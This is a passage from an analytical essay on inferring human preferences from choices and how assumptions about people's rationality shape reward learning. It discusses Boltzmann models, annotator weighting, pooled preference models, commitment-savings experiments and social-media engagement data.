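These early studies all used simulated behaviour in simple settings, and researchers have since tried to fit similar models to records of real people. Some attribute apparent errors to the time and effort that thinking takes. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis, in which researchers explain thinking as the best use of limited computational resources.

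Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann model makes each choice depend only on how good the option really is, not on how hard that value is to work out. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. The Boltzmann model can't explain this change, because the walk to the orange star is no longer than before.

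Their alternative gives each person a budget, which is the number of steps of planning she does before acting:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goals, budget)

The sum runs over all possible budgets. Jacob and colleagues use planning procedures that can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. To work out what someone would do after twenty steps of planning, a computer has to go through the first nineteen anyway, so it can test the smaller budgets with almost no extra computation.

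In the maze, they simulated five people with budgets between 1 and 20. Their model predicted 44 percent of moves in new situations, compared with 20 percent for the Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. This was an easy test, because the simulated people planned exactly as the model assumed.

The gains were much smaller with real people. When Jacob and colleagues grouped chess players by rating, their model predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for an existing method that also allowed for differences between players. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, their model did slightly better than the Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped players by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

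The estimated budgets may be more useful than the predictions. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as they should if they measure how much people think. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so a father who lets his daughter beat him would appear to have a small budget.

The distinction between thinking little and caring little has practical consequences. If the shilling is deposited for thirty years at 5 percent, a labourer who works out only the first year's interest sees a gain of about a halfpenny, while one who works out all thirty years sees a gain of more than three shillings. Printing the final sum on the notice should change the mind of a labourer who turned the deposit down because he stopped calculating, but it should make much less difference to one who turned it down because he cares little about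 the distant future.

### Known bias, unknown goal

Even a designer who knows exactly how someone discounts may be unable to work out what that person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show this mathematically. Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, and each comes one step after the last. With k at 1, joining and exercising seems worthwhile from home:

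−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has joined, exercising no longer seems worthwhile:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

If she is naive, she joins and then goes home without exercising. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute planner, who joins and exercises because she sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. A designer therefore has to know how the woman deals with her changing preferences as well as how steeply she discounts.

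Suppose the designer knows that she is naive and that k is 1, and has unlimited records of her choices. A second woman with very different values would still behave identically:

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining | −1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Value of the later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Advantage of joining over going home, seen from home | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, seen at the gym | −1 | −1 |
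| Undiscounted total from joining and exercising | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total from joining and then going home | −1 | 1 |

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of each choice depends only on the advantages in the fourth and fifth rows, which are the same for both women. But to help them achieve the highest undiscounted total, the designer should encourage the first woman to exercise and leave the second alone, because the second likes being a member and gets nothing out of exercise.

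Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. They consider tasks that end after a limited number of steps and give the person some control over what happens. Whatever her true rewards are, other rewards fit her behaviour equally well but lead to different advice for someone who discounts exponentially. The only exception is when the exponential rate matches the way she discounts the next step. The result covers both hyperbolic discounters and people who look a fixed number of steps ahead.

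Watching the two women make the same two decisions at the gym will never distinguish them, but more varied evidence could help because the designer already knows the planner. For example, she could find out whether each woman would pay for the same benefit without having to exercise, which the first would do and the second would not.

### Language models as judges of people

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they might already represent how people err. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had people's actual decisions. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

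Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict what people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the highest average payoff. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to those of the human participants.

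A system that overestimates how well people calculate is likely to mistake their errors for preferences. If a labourer buys a raffle ticket because he misjudges his chances, the system may infer that he enjoys risk.

Liu and colleagues also tested how language models infer preferences from choices, using 47 examples from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). In one example, someone chooses a single candy over a bundle of four others, which is strong evidence that he likes that candy. In another, he chooses a bundle of four that includes the same candy over a single different one, which is weak evidence because he may just want more candy. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human participants at 0.97.

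Liu and colleagues conclude that people also interpret others as if they were rational. Jern and colleagues' findings support a weaker version of this claim. Their participants' judgements fitted a version of the Boltzmann model, and in one experiment, participants did not expect others to choose perfectly. Either way, if people share a mistaken view of how others choose, a system's inferences can match theirs and still be wrong about what someone wants. This limits what Evans and colleagues can show by comparing their model with human judges.

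The language models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2024, and other models have different faults. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models simulated people as more risk-averse than they were. The simulations were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), some models were more risk-averse than human participants and others more risk-seeking. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) contrasts the risky choices of reasoning models with those of conversational ones, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses cognitive theory to evaluate how language models decide.

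### Predicting choices without judging them

Training language models on records of human choices can make them much better at predicting people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did. It also worked when the researchers changed the story or structure of an experiment, and in entirely new domains. The researchers treat these results as evidence that one model can capture a wide range of human behaviour.

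Centaur might well predict that the labourer will spend his shilling, but its developers trained it to reproduce choices, not to identify which are mistakes. A model may also predict behaviour accurately without reproducing the thinking behind it.

Centaur's developers reply in part by using it to improve simpler theories. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simpler rule did not, then used these to revise the rule. This can help psychologists better describe how people weigh conflicting advice, for example, but someone still has to decide which ways of weighing it are mistaken.

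Shah and colleagues' simulations show that a method can predict people's moves well but infer their goals badly. They tested each method's predictions after the walls in the grid had changed. The best predictor of an optimal person's moves was a method that had started without assuming near-optimality. It predicted 72 percent of her moves, but pursuing the goals it inferred earned less than 3 percent of the possible reward. The exact calculation predicted only 26 percent of her moves, perhaps partly because several moves were often equally good, but pursuing the goals it inferred earned 98 percent.

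### Bias or taste

A designer who writes an error into a model at least commits herself to predictions. Suppose she thinks that a labourer discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward by one plus the number of weeks until he gets it. A good dinner is worth 2 to him on the day he eats it, and saving the money instead would be worth 3 a week later. On payday, the savings seem worth only 1.5, so he buys the dinner. But if he considers the same choice ten weeks in advance, the dinner seems worth 2/11 and the savings 3/12. The model therefore predicts that he will agree today to have the money held back from his wages in ten weeks' time, and if he refuses, something in the model is wrong.

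If he agrees, she still has to decide how to treat k when she judges his welfare. If she calls it a bias, she removes it and concludes that saving is better for him by 1. If she calls it a taste, she keeps it and concludes that the dinner is better for him on payday by 0.5. The model predicts the same behaviour either way, so choosing between these conclusions requires a normative assumption. His change of mind does not settle the question, because either choice could be the better guide to his welfare, as with his Monday resolutions.

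Jevons never measured his q's, so he never had to defend a figure for labourers or anyone else. If he had proposed separate figures for labourers and clerks, Mill could have checked whether the figures still fitted when wages rose or work became steadier. Mill could also have accepted both figures and denied that the labourers were making a mistake.

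## When a learning system treats some people as less reliable

The designer of a value-learning system can easily give two groups different values of β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann model. A low β is a milder criticism than the short-sightedness Jevons attributed to labourers, because it implies that people make random mistakes rather than systematic ones. It still implies that their choices are weaker evidence of what they want, and it can determine which group's preferences prevail when the two disagree.

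### Two groups and one building

Suppose a town can afford either a reading room or a bathhouse, and asks 100 clerks and 100 labourers which they prefer. Ninety clerks choose the reading room and 60 labourers choose the bathhouse. Assume everyone within a group has the same rewards, so the minority in each group chose by mistake. In the Boltzmann model, β times the difference in reward between the two options equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of majority to minority choices. That product is ln(90/10), or 2.20, for the clerks and ln(60/40), or 0.41, for the labourers.

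To compare what the two groups stand to gain, the designer has to divide each product by that group's β, but the choices don't determine β's value.

| | Clerks' gain from the reading room | Labourers' gain from the bathhouse | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| β is 1 for both groups | 2.20 | 0.41 | Reading room |
| β is 1 for clerks and 0.1 for labourers | 2.20 | 4.05 | Bathhouse |

Both rows predict exactly the choices the town observed.

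The bathhouse wins whenever the labourers' β is less than about 18 percent of the clerks'. If clerks pick the better of two options 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 more, labourers with 18 percent of the clerks' β would pick it only 55 percent of the time. The designer may find this hard to believe of any group of adults, but her doubt comes from what she already thinks about labourers, not from their answers.

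She may also be wrong that the labourers slipped. Perhaps 60 of them want a bathhouse, the other 40 already have a tap at home, and each man would give the same answer again tomorrow. She can partly check this by asking them again. If nobody changes his answer, slips probably don't explain the split, and the choices show which building each man prefers but not how strongly.

### Dividing by β and multiplying by it

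A designer who thinks that labourers slip more often can use this belief to increase or reduce their influence. In the second row of the table, she increased it. She reasoned that people who slip so often and still lean towards the bathhouse must care about it a lot, so she divided by 0.1, which made their stake ten times larger.

Designers more often assume that everyone shares one reward function and reports on it with more or less accuracy. It then makes sense to rely on the more accurate reports. If r is the advantage of the reading room for everybody, the value of r that best fits the answers satisfies

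Σ βᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 if person i chose the reading room and 0 if not, and Pᵢ is the probability of that choice according to the model. The equation multiplies each answer by the person's β, so a labourer's answer now counts for a tenth of a clerk's.

| | Equal β | Labourers' β is a tenth of the clerks' |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one reward function | Reading room by 0.62 | Reading room by 2.04 |
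| Each group has its own, and the designer averages them | Reading room by 0.90 | Bathhouse by 0.93 |

The same low estimate of the labourers' accuracy therefore strengthens the case for the reading room under one assumption and reverses it under the other.

The figures in the top row fit the answers badly. If the reading room were better for everyone, labourers with any positive β would choose it more than half the time, and a group of 100 would very rarely produce 60 votes for the bathhouse. The designer could conclude that the groups want different things. She could also keep the shared reward function and give the labourers a negative β or a systematic bias, which would change her judgement of them from careless to wrong.

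### Annotators who disagree with the majority

AI developers pay annotators to label examples and compare answers, and some annotators are careless. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each observer errs when nobody knows the right answers, as when several clinicians assess the same patients. The method assumes every question has one correct answer. A computer can start by treating the majority's answer to each question as correct and counting how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then works out the probable answers again, giving more weight to annotators who disagreed less often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

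In the simplest version, with two possible answers, an annotator who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). Someone who is right 95 percent of the time gets 2.94 and someone who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so one annotator of the first kind outweighs seven of the second. This is a good rule if the seven are rushing through the questions. Counting every answer equally would not be neutral either, because careless answers would reduce the influence of people who had thought about the question, and those people may well belong to the group the designer is worried about.

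The rule fails when annotators want different things. Suppose 70 clerks and 30 labourers compare 100 pairs of answers to questions about money. They all agree on 50 pairs. On the other 50, the clerks prefer the answer that recommends saving and the labourers prefer the one that recommends paying off the shopkeeper first. Because the clerks are the majority, the method rates them as always right and the labourers as right half the time. A labourer's weight is then ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, so his choices have no effect on the result. If the developer had hired 70 labourers and 30 clerks, the clerks' choices would have had no effect instead.

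Agreement can mislead on questions of fact too. If 70 of 100 annotators leave out compound interest when calculating what a deposit will be worth in thirty years, the method will treat the 30 who got it right as unreliable. A developer can catch this by including some questions whose answers she knows, but she has no such answers for questions like whether a labourer should pay his debts before he saves.

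### Asking the less rational teacher

Researchers on reward learning often call the people who give feedback teachers. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found a reason not to ignore teachers who make mistakes. They simulated a system that had to learn how much people value a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans. At each of 100 steps, the system asked one of 21 simulated teachers, whose rationality (β) ranged from 0 to 4, to compare two restaurants. The system learned more accurately when it picked the teacher whose answer it expected to be most informative than when it always asked the most rational one.

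The learning system mostly asked high-β teachers at first, to find out whether a difference between restaurants was good or bad, and lower-β teachers later, to find out how much it mattered. As with the labourer who slipped on a fifth of paydays, how often a teacher slips shows how large the difference is.

The system knew every teacher's β in advance, and all the teachers had the same tastes. Barnett and colleagues leave to later work the case where teachers disagree about which restaurants are best.

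*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) drops the first of these assumptions and shows how to estimate β. If two teachers compare the same pair of options, and one picks the better option 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, their log odds are 2.20 and 0.41. If both gain equally from the better option, dividing the second figure by the first cancels out that gain and gives the ratio of their βs, so the second teacher's β is 18 percent of the first's. In 100 simulations with two teachers, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate, although it implies a typical error of about a quarter on a scale where the larger β is 1.

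The gain cancels out only under the assumption that all teachers share one utility function. Otherwise, the second teacher may be no more prone to error than the first, but care less than a fifth as much about which option she gets. A designer who applied the method to people with different stakes would mistake weaker preferences for irrationality.

If she knows how much each teacher stands to gain, she can calculate β directly. For example, she might pay a shilling for each correct sum. But a shilling matters more to a labourer than to a clerk, so the labourer has more reason to take care. She would also have to assume that people make mistakes as often in other tasks as they do in sums. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives some reason to doubt this. In its user study, the researchers had people either demonstrate a task, which they made hard,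 or compare two options, which they made easy. Fitting β to people's behaviour worked better than using a default value for the demonstrations, but was only no worse for the comparisons. A group that gets harder questions could therefore look less rational than a group that gets easy ones.

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could be correlated with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates are biased, a system that chooses its own teachers may rarely ask some groups anything. They suggest limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions and auditing the estimates for demographic bias. The limits would help whatever the reason the groups' estimates differ. Auditing is harder, because an auditor who finds lower estimates for one group still has to work out whether its members make more mistakes, care less or want something else.

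### What pooled comparisons add up to

Most developers fit one reward model to all annotators' comparisons, as if a single person had made them, instead of estimating a β for each annotator. Freedman and colleagues point out that three well-known projects on training language models did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed on 23 to 37 percent of comparisons. Those rates do not show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, or whether it was related to class, sex or nationality.

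Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a model learns from pooled answers. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the model's data. This includes the annotator's identity, the day, the instructions she was following and any irrationality on her part, so they model a difference in values and a mistake in the same way.

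In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students in the United States apply to college, and asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose that a paragraph about the grant makes 80 percent of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 percent better off by 50 units each. The average user gains 9.2 units, but four in five comparisons favor the answer without the paragraph, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The poorer students lose out, although nobody has made a mistake or rated them as unreliable, because they can report only which answer they prefer, not how much they need it.

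Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

Suppose 60 clerks and 40 labourers compare three pieces of advice about where to put spare money. The clerks rank railway shares first, a savings bank second and a burial club third. The labourers rank the savings bank first, the burial club second and the shares third.

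| | Wins against shares | Wins against savings bank | Wins against burial club | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway shares | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Savings bank | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Burial club | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model learns to recommend the savings bank, although a majority prefer shares. If the developer had left the burial club out of the comparisons, the model would have recommended shares. The clerks could also get the model to recommend shares by pretending to like the savings bank least. The savings bank's average would fall to 40 percent, the burial club's would rise to 50, and shares would come first with 60. A developer who then looked for unreliable annotators could easily miss the clerks, since their answers would be consistent.

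Pooling does less harm when hidden context is noise that affects every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the model then usually ranks options by their average value to people, as the developer would want. But they also prove that, in general, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their remedy is a model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. In one version of the model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. The lower share showed that people were judging by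 different standards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of these prompts. When they used another version of their model and judged each answer by the low end of its range of predicted scores, the figure fell to 13 percent, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

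However, a wide range shows that people's judgements vary, but not why. Caution also doesn't settle whose judgement should count. In the college example, a cautious designer would leave the grant out if they worried most about annoying well-off students, but include it if they worried most about a poor student missing it.

### Separate models for separate people

A developer can also model the population as several types of user, each with its own reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single reward function cannot capture the combined preferences of such users. Suppose every user values option A 4 points above option C, but half value option B the same as C and the other half value it the same as A. With β at 1, about 74 percent of users choose A over B, and 74 percent choose B over C. A single Boltzmann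 model that fits both figures predicts that 89 percent will choose A over C, but 98 percent actually do.

Shirali and colleagues propose a training method that works if every type of user judges every pair. But it learns only from the pairs on which all the types agree, so it needs a lot of data and discards every disagreement between types. Other researchers model each user separately. Freedman and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Sriyash Poddar and others that infers a hidden variable for each user, and a 2026 proposal by Freedman to represent different people's values explicitly when a system filters its output.

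A personal model avoids much of the trouble with β. If a system only advises one labourer, the same option is best for him whether his β is 1 or 0.1. The trouble returns when the system has to divide something between people, such as the town's money. A personal model also doesn't correct systematic errors such as short-sightedness.

### Edgeworth on the capacity for happiness

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth gave some people less weight without claiming that they chose badly. He held that a person who gets more pleasure than another from the same means has a greater capacity for happiness. A planner who wants the greatest total pleasure should therefore give that person more. Suppose spending c shillings brings one man a benefit of 2 ln c and another a benefit of ln c. With 90 shillings to divide, the planner gets the highest total by giving the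 first man 60 and the second 30, even if the second always knows what he likes and buys it.

Edgeworth thought that capacity for pleasure differed between classes of people and linked the differences to evolution. Peart and Levy report that he even considered people whose lifetime pleasure comes to zero or less, and endorsed Francis Galton's proposal to move such people into celibate monasteries. Pigou conceded in *The Economics of Welfare* that if the rich were inherently able to get more satisfaction than the poor from any given income, it would be seriously doubtful whether transfers to the poor increased welfare.

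In the Boltzmann model, a low capacity for happiness and a high rate of error have the same effect on choices. The labourers' product of 0.41 could mean that they gain little from the bathhouse and choose carefully, or that they gain a lot and choose carelessly. A designer who sets β equal for everyone has chosen the first explanation, perhaps without noticing, because this attributes every difference in the odds to a difference in how much people stand to gain. She may think of equal β as the egalitarian assumption, since it treats everyone as equally competent.

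Edgeworth also suggested a common unit for comparing people's pleasures, the smallest difference a person can notice. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) develop this idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* and argue that economists can obtain the unit from consumers' choices alone. In a 2016 draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, they weight each person's utility by the inverse of that person's just noticeable difference.

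This would remove the ambiguity in the Boltzmann model. Suppose a designer calls a difference noticeable if the person picks the better option 75 percent of the time. That difference is ln 3 divided by β, or about 1.1/β. If she measures each group's gain r in these units, she gets βr/1.1, and the choices reveal βr. The reading room then wins by 2.20 to 0.41 (before dividing by 1.1) whatever the labourers' β is. But the rule counts a person's pleasure for less if he discriminates less finely between options. If a labourer makes more mistakes because he answers the town's question after a twelve-hour shift, his bath counts for less than if he had answered when rested.

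An observer can assign a group a number for its capacity for happiness, its discount rate or its β. An article on Econlib uses the term "parametric racism" for the theory that supposedly inferior races differ from Anglo-Saxons in one or more such parameters. Its examples include Irving Fisher, who contrasted the "improvident" Irish with the "provident Scotch" and compared people with weak wills to workmen who spend their pay in a grogshop on Saturday night. A designer can estimate β separately for each group without sharing this view, because her estimates can come out either way and she can publish them for others to check. But if she assumes a lower β for one group without estimating it, she has no better evidence than Fisher did.

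Peart and Levy point out that in the same book, Edgeworth describes Robinson Crusoe offering Friday wages for his labour, and treats both as able to judge what is better for them. Neither has to accept a bargain that leaves him worse off than working alone, so if Robinson offers too little, Friday can refuse and farm his own land. Edgeworth therefore didn't need to measure Friday's capacity for happiness or how often he makes mistakes. The labourers who wanted a bathhouse have no such protection, because once the town has spent its money on the reading room, they can't take their share and build something else.

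## Letting people judge their own mistakes

A designer who thinks the labourers answered carelessly could ask them whether they agree. A choice would then count as a mistake only if the person who made it would call it one. This might also avoid the circular reasoning Bernheim describes, in which economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, but infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. But people judge their own choices by doing or saying something else, such as locking their money away or answering a survey, and that can be mistaken too.

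### Accounts that people lock against themselves

A man who asks his employer to hold back a shilling seems to expect that he would otherwise spend it and to think that he shouldn't. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, looked for similar requests at a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them a new account. Clients chose a date or a savings goal and, except in emergencies, could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction, but 202 of the 710 (28 percent) opened one.

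After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. This difference was about four-fifths of what clients had held at the start, although the estimate is imprecise. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money six months away were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account than other women, as we would expect if they knew their own weakness. The difference among men was small and could easily be due to chance.

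A year later, half the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so many clients had accepted a restriction and hardly used it. However, 110 accounts with a chosen date had matured by then, and clients left the money in 109 of them. This is better evidence than the decision to open an account, because these clients were free to take the money and didn't. But many of the accounts held so little that some clients may not have bothered to withdraw it.

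Some clients may have needed only encouragement, so Ashraf and colleagues had marketers visit another group and urge them to save in their ordinary accounts. Offering the new account did not raise average savings significantly more than these visits did, but clients offered it were about six percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

*Save More Tomorrow (TM)* (Thaler and Benartzi 2004) reports on a plan that asked American employees to commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. At the first company to try it, employees who were unwilling to follow an adviser's suggestion to save more immediately were offered the plan instead. Of these, 78 percent joined, and 80 percent of the joiners were still in it after their fourth pay rise. Joiners' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months.

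Someone who refuses to save today but agrees to save next year may have weak willpower, or he may be unable to spare any money until his wages rise. Employees also chose whether to join, so people who were about to save more anyway may have been more likely to sign up.

Employers can instead make such increases automatic for everyone who does not opt out. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, find that this adds less to long-run savings than early results suggested, because employees change jobs, withdraw their balances and opt out. In an earlier version of the study, cited by Laibson and Beshears (2024), the automatic increases raised long-run saving by 0.2 percent of income, and only 39 percent of employees accepted the first increase. These employees had not asked for the increases, so their behaviour doesn't contradict Thaler and Benartzi's results, but it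 does show why an employer should not assume that everyone wants the increases that the volunteers wanted.

### Paying to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give the best reason to doubt that people who restrict themselves are correcting a mistake. They offered members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so a member who picks it seems to want an incentive to go. They then offered the same members $80 only if they made fewer visits than that target.

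| Number of visits | Chose $80 only for reaching it |
|---|---|
| 8 | 64% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 32% |

Between 27 and 34 percent chose the contracts for fewer visits. In the published version (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021), about half of the people who chose a contract for more visits also chose one for fewer.

It is hard to see how someone could think he exercises both too little and too much. Carrera and colleagues found that participants had not simply confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention. The researchers think many people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, so some accept contracts they have no use for.

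They also devised a more sensitive measure. Suppose a member expects to go eight times if she is paid a certain sum per visit. Raising that sum by 10 cents would bring her about 80 cents more, so if she is happy with how often she expects to go, she should value the increase at about 80 cents. If she would pay a dollar for it, she seems to value the incentive to go more often at the extra 20 cents. On average, participants valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00. Many therefore did seem to think they exercised too little, but this measure was unrelated to who chose the contracts.

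Carrera and colleagues told some participants how often they had been going to the gym, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. Fewer of these participants then chose contracts for more visits. People who see their own weakness more clearly also see that they may lose the $80. The contracts did make people exercise more, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who took them lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. These estimates rely on a model of how people discount the future, and the same contracts might work better in other settings.

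Savers can lose money in this way too. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income people in the Philippines could agree to save in regular instalments and choose their own penalty for missing them. Of those who signed up, 55 percent defaulted, and the contract appeared to harm a majority, perhaps because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them saving. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that 27 percent of people in the experiment accepted the instalment plan and 42 percent accepted an account that only restricted withdrawals. The second account seems a safer way to help people who ask for it, since they pay no penalty if they fail to save.

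These results weaken what an observer can infer from the labourer's request to his employer. An observer thought that only 5 percent of men who prefer the dinner would make such a request, and she concluded that there was an 89 percent probability that he preferred saving but gave in to temptation. If 30 percent would make it and her other figures stay the same, the odds between preferring the dinner, giving in to temptation and usually managing to save become 24 to 48 to 2, so the probability that he gave in falls to 65 percent. His request is still evidence, but she would need to find out whether he understood what he was asking for.

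### Choosing a principle and then breaking it

People can also judge a choice after they have made it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which principles they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. A principle that a participant adopted could then determine a choice between lotteries for them. Next, participants chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the principles. Finally, they saw where their choices conflicted with the principles they had adopted, and they could change either, both or neither.

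Participants adopted the six principles about 85 percent of the time. They adopted the opposites of those principles (such as picking C over A in the example) only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them. But people who had adopted a principle broke it about as often as people who had not. When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a principle they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the principle in 47 percent of cases, gave up the principle in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

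I think the 47 percent is good evidence that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes, because they could just as easily have blamed the principle. The unresolved cases are harder to interpret. Some participants may not have understood the conflict, while others may have thought the principle was right in general but not for that choice. An observer who treated every violation as a mistake would overrule both groups. In a shorter online experiment, people with lower scores on a reasoning test were more likely to bring their choices into line with the principle. They may have made more slips or been more willing to defer to a rule, and an observer comparing groups would need to know which.

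People can also reject a principle that experts regard as rational. Slovic and Tversky (1974) used a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. A version of it has 100 lottery tickets, one of which wins:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1 million | $1 million | The same prize in both options |
| Risky option | Nothing | $5 million | The same prize in both options |

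If tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, the safe option guarantees $1 million, and many people take it. If those tickets pay nothing, many of these people switch to the risky option. This switch violates the sure-thing principle, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. Allais thought the switch was reasonable. Slovic and Tversky gave each participant an argument for the view they had not followed, then let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common response.

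They had only 29 participants, who were not playing for real money. But researchers later got a similar result with 147 participants who could win real money. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading an argument in its favour. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument. The overall share who broke it was about 41 percent both before and after, so the arguments changed many people's minds but did not bring the group closer to agreement.

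Nielsen and Rehbeck avoided this problem by showing people only their own conflicting answers. Even so, of the participants with a conflict over the sure-thing principle, 34 percent changed their choices, 16 percent gave up the principle, and about half did neither. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people regard such violations as mistakes, so it is too early to say which result is typical.

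These principles don't specify how much a labourer should save, but an observer could still borrow the procedure. She could ask him at a quiet time before payday whether he wants a rule for it, show him later where he broke the rule, and let him change it or his plans for next time. Mill would probably have approved because, according to Peart, he thought people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience. But the labourer might give a different answer to his employer than to his brother, and he might give in to whoever argued last.

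### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies record what their users click on, and they can also ask users what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect ten posts from each user's personalised feed, where Twitter ranked posts largely by how likely the user was to react to them. They also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts without being told which set each came from.

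In the personalised feed, 62 percent of political posts expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 percent and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the posts in the personalised feed overall, but they did not prefer its political posts. So clicks were a reasonable guide to what people wanted for much of the feed, but a poor one for political posts.

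Milli and colleagues also ranked the collected posts by whether users said they wanted to see posts like them. This ranking reduced anger and hostility but tended to favour posts from the user's own side. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether people are better off hearing from their opponents, which the survey did not settle.

A user who says she wants fewer angry posts may be describing the person she would like to be. Bernheim suspects that people often weigh the different parts of their experience only when someone asks them to, which would mean that they form survey answers on the spot, just as they choose what to click. A survey answer can therefore conflict with a click without the click being a mistake.

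Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer a theory of the disagreement in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, the user has an impulsive side, which sometimes makes her read the next post, and a reflective side, which decides only when the impulse is absent. In a simplified version, the first post is worth 5 to her reflective side and later ones are worth nothing, while each post takes up time worth 1. She would like to stop after the first, but after each post there is some chance that impulse keeps her reading.

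| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average number of posts she reads | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −5 |

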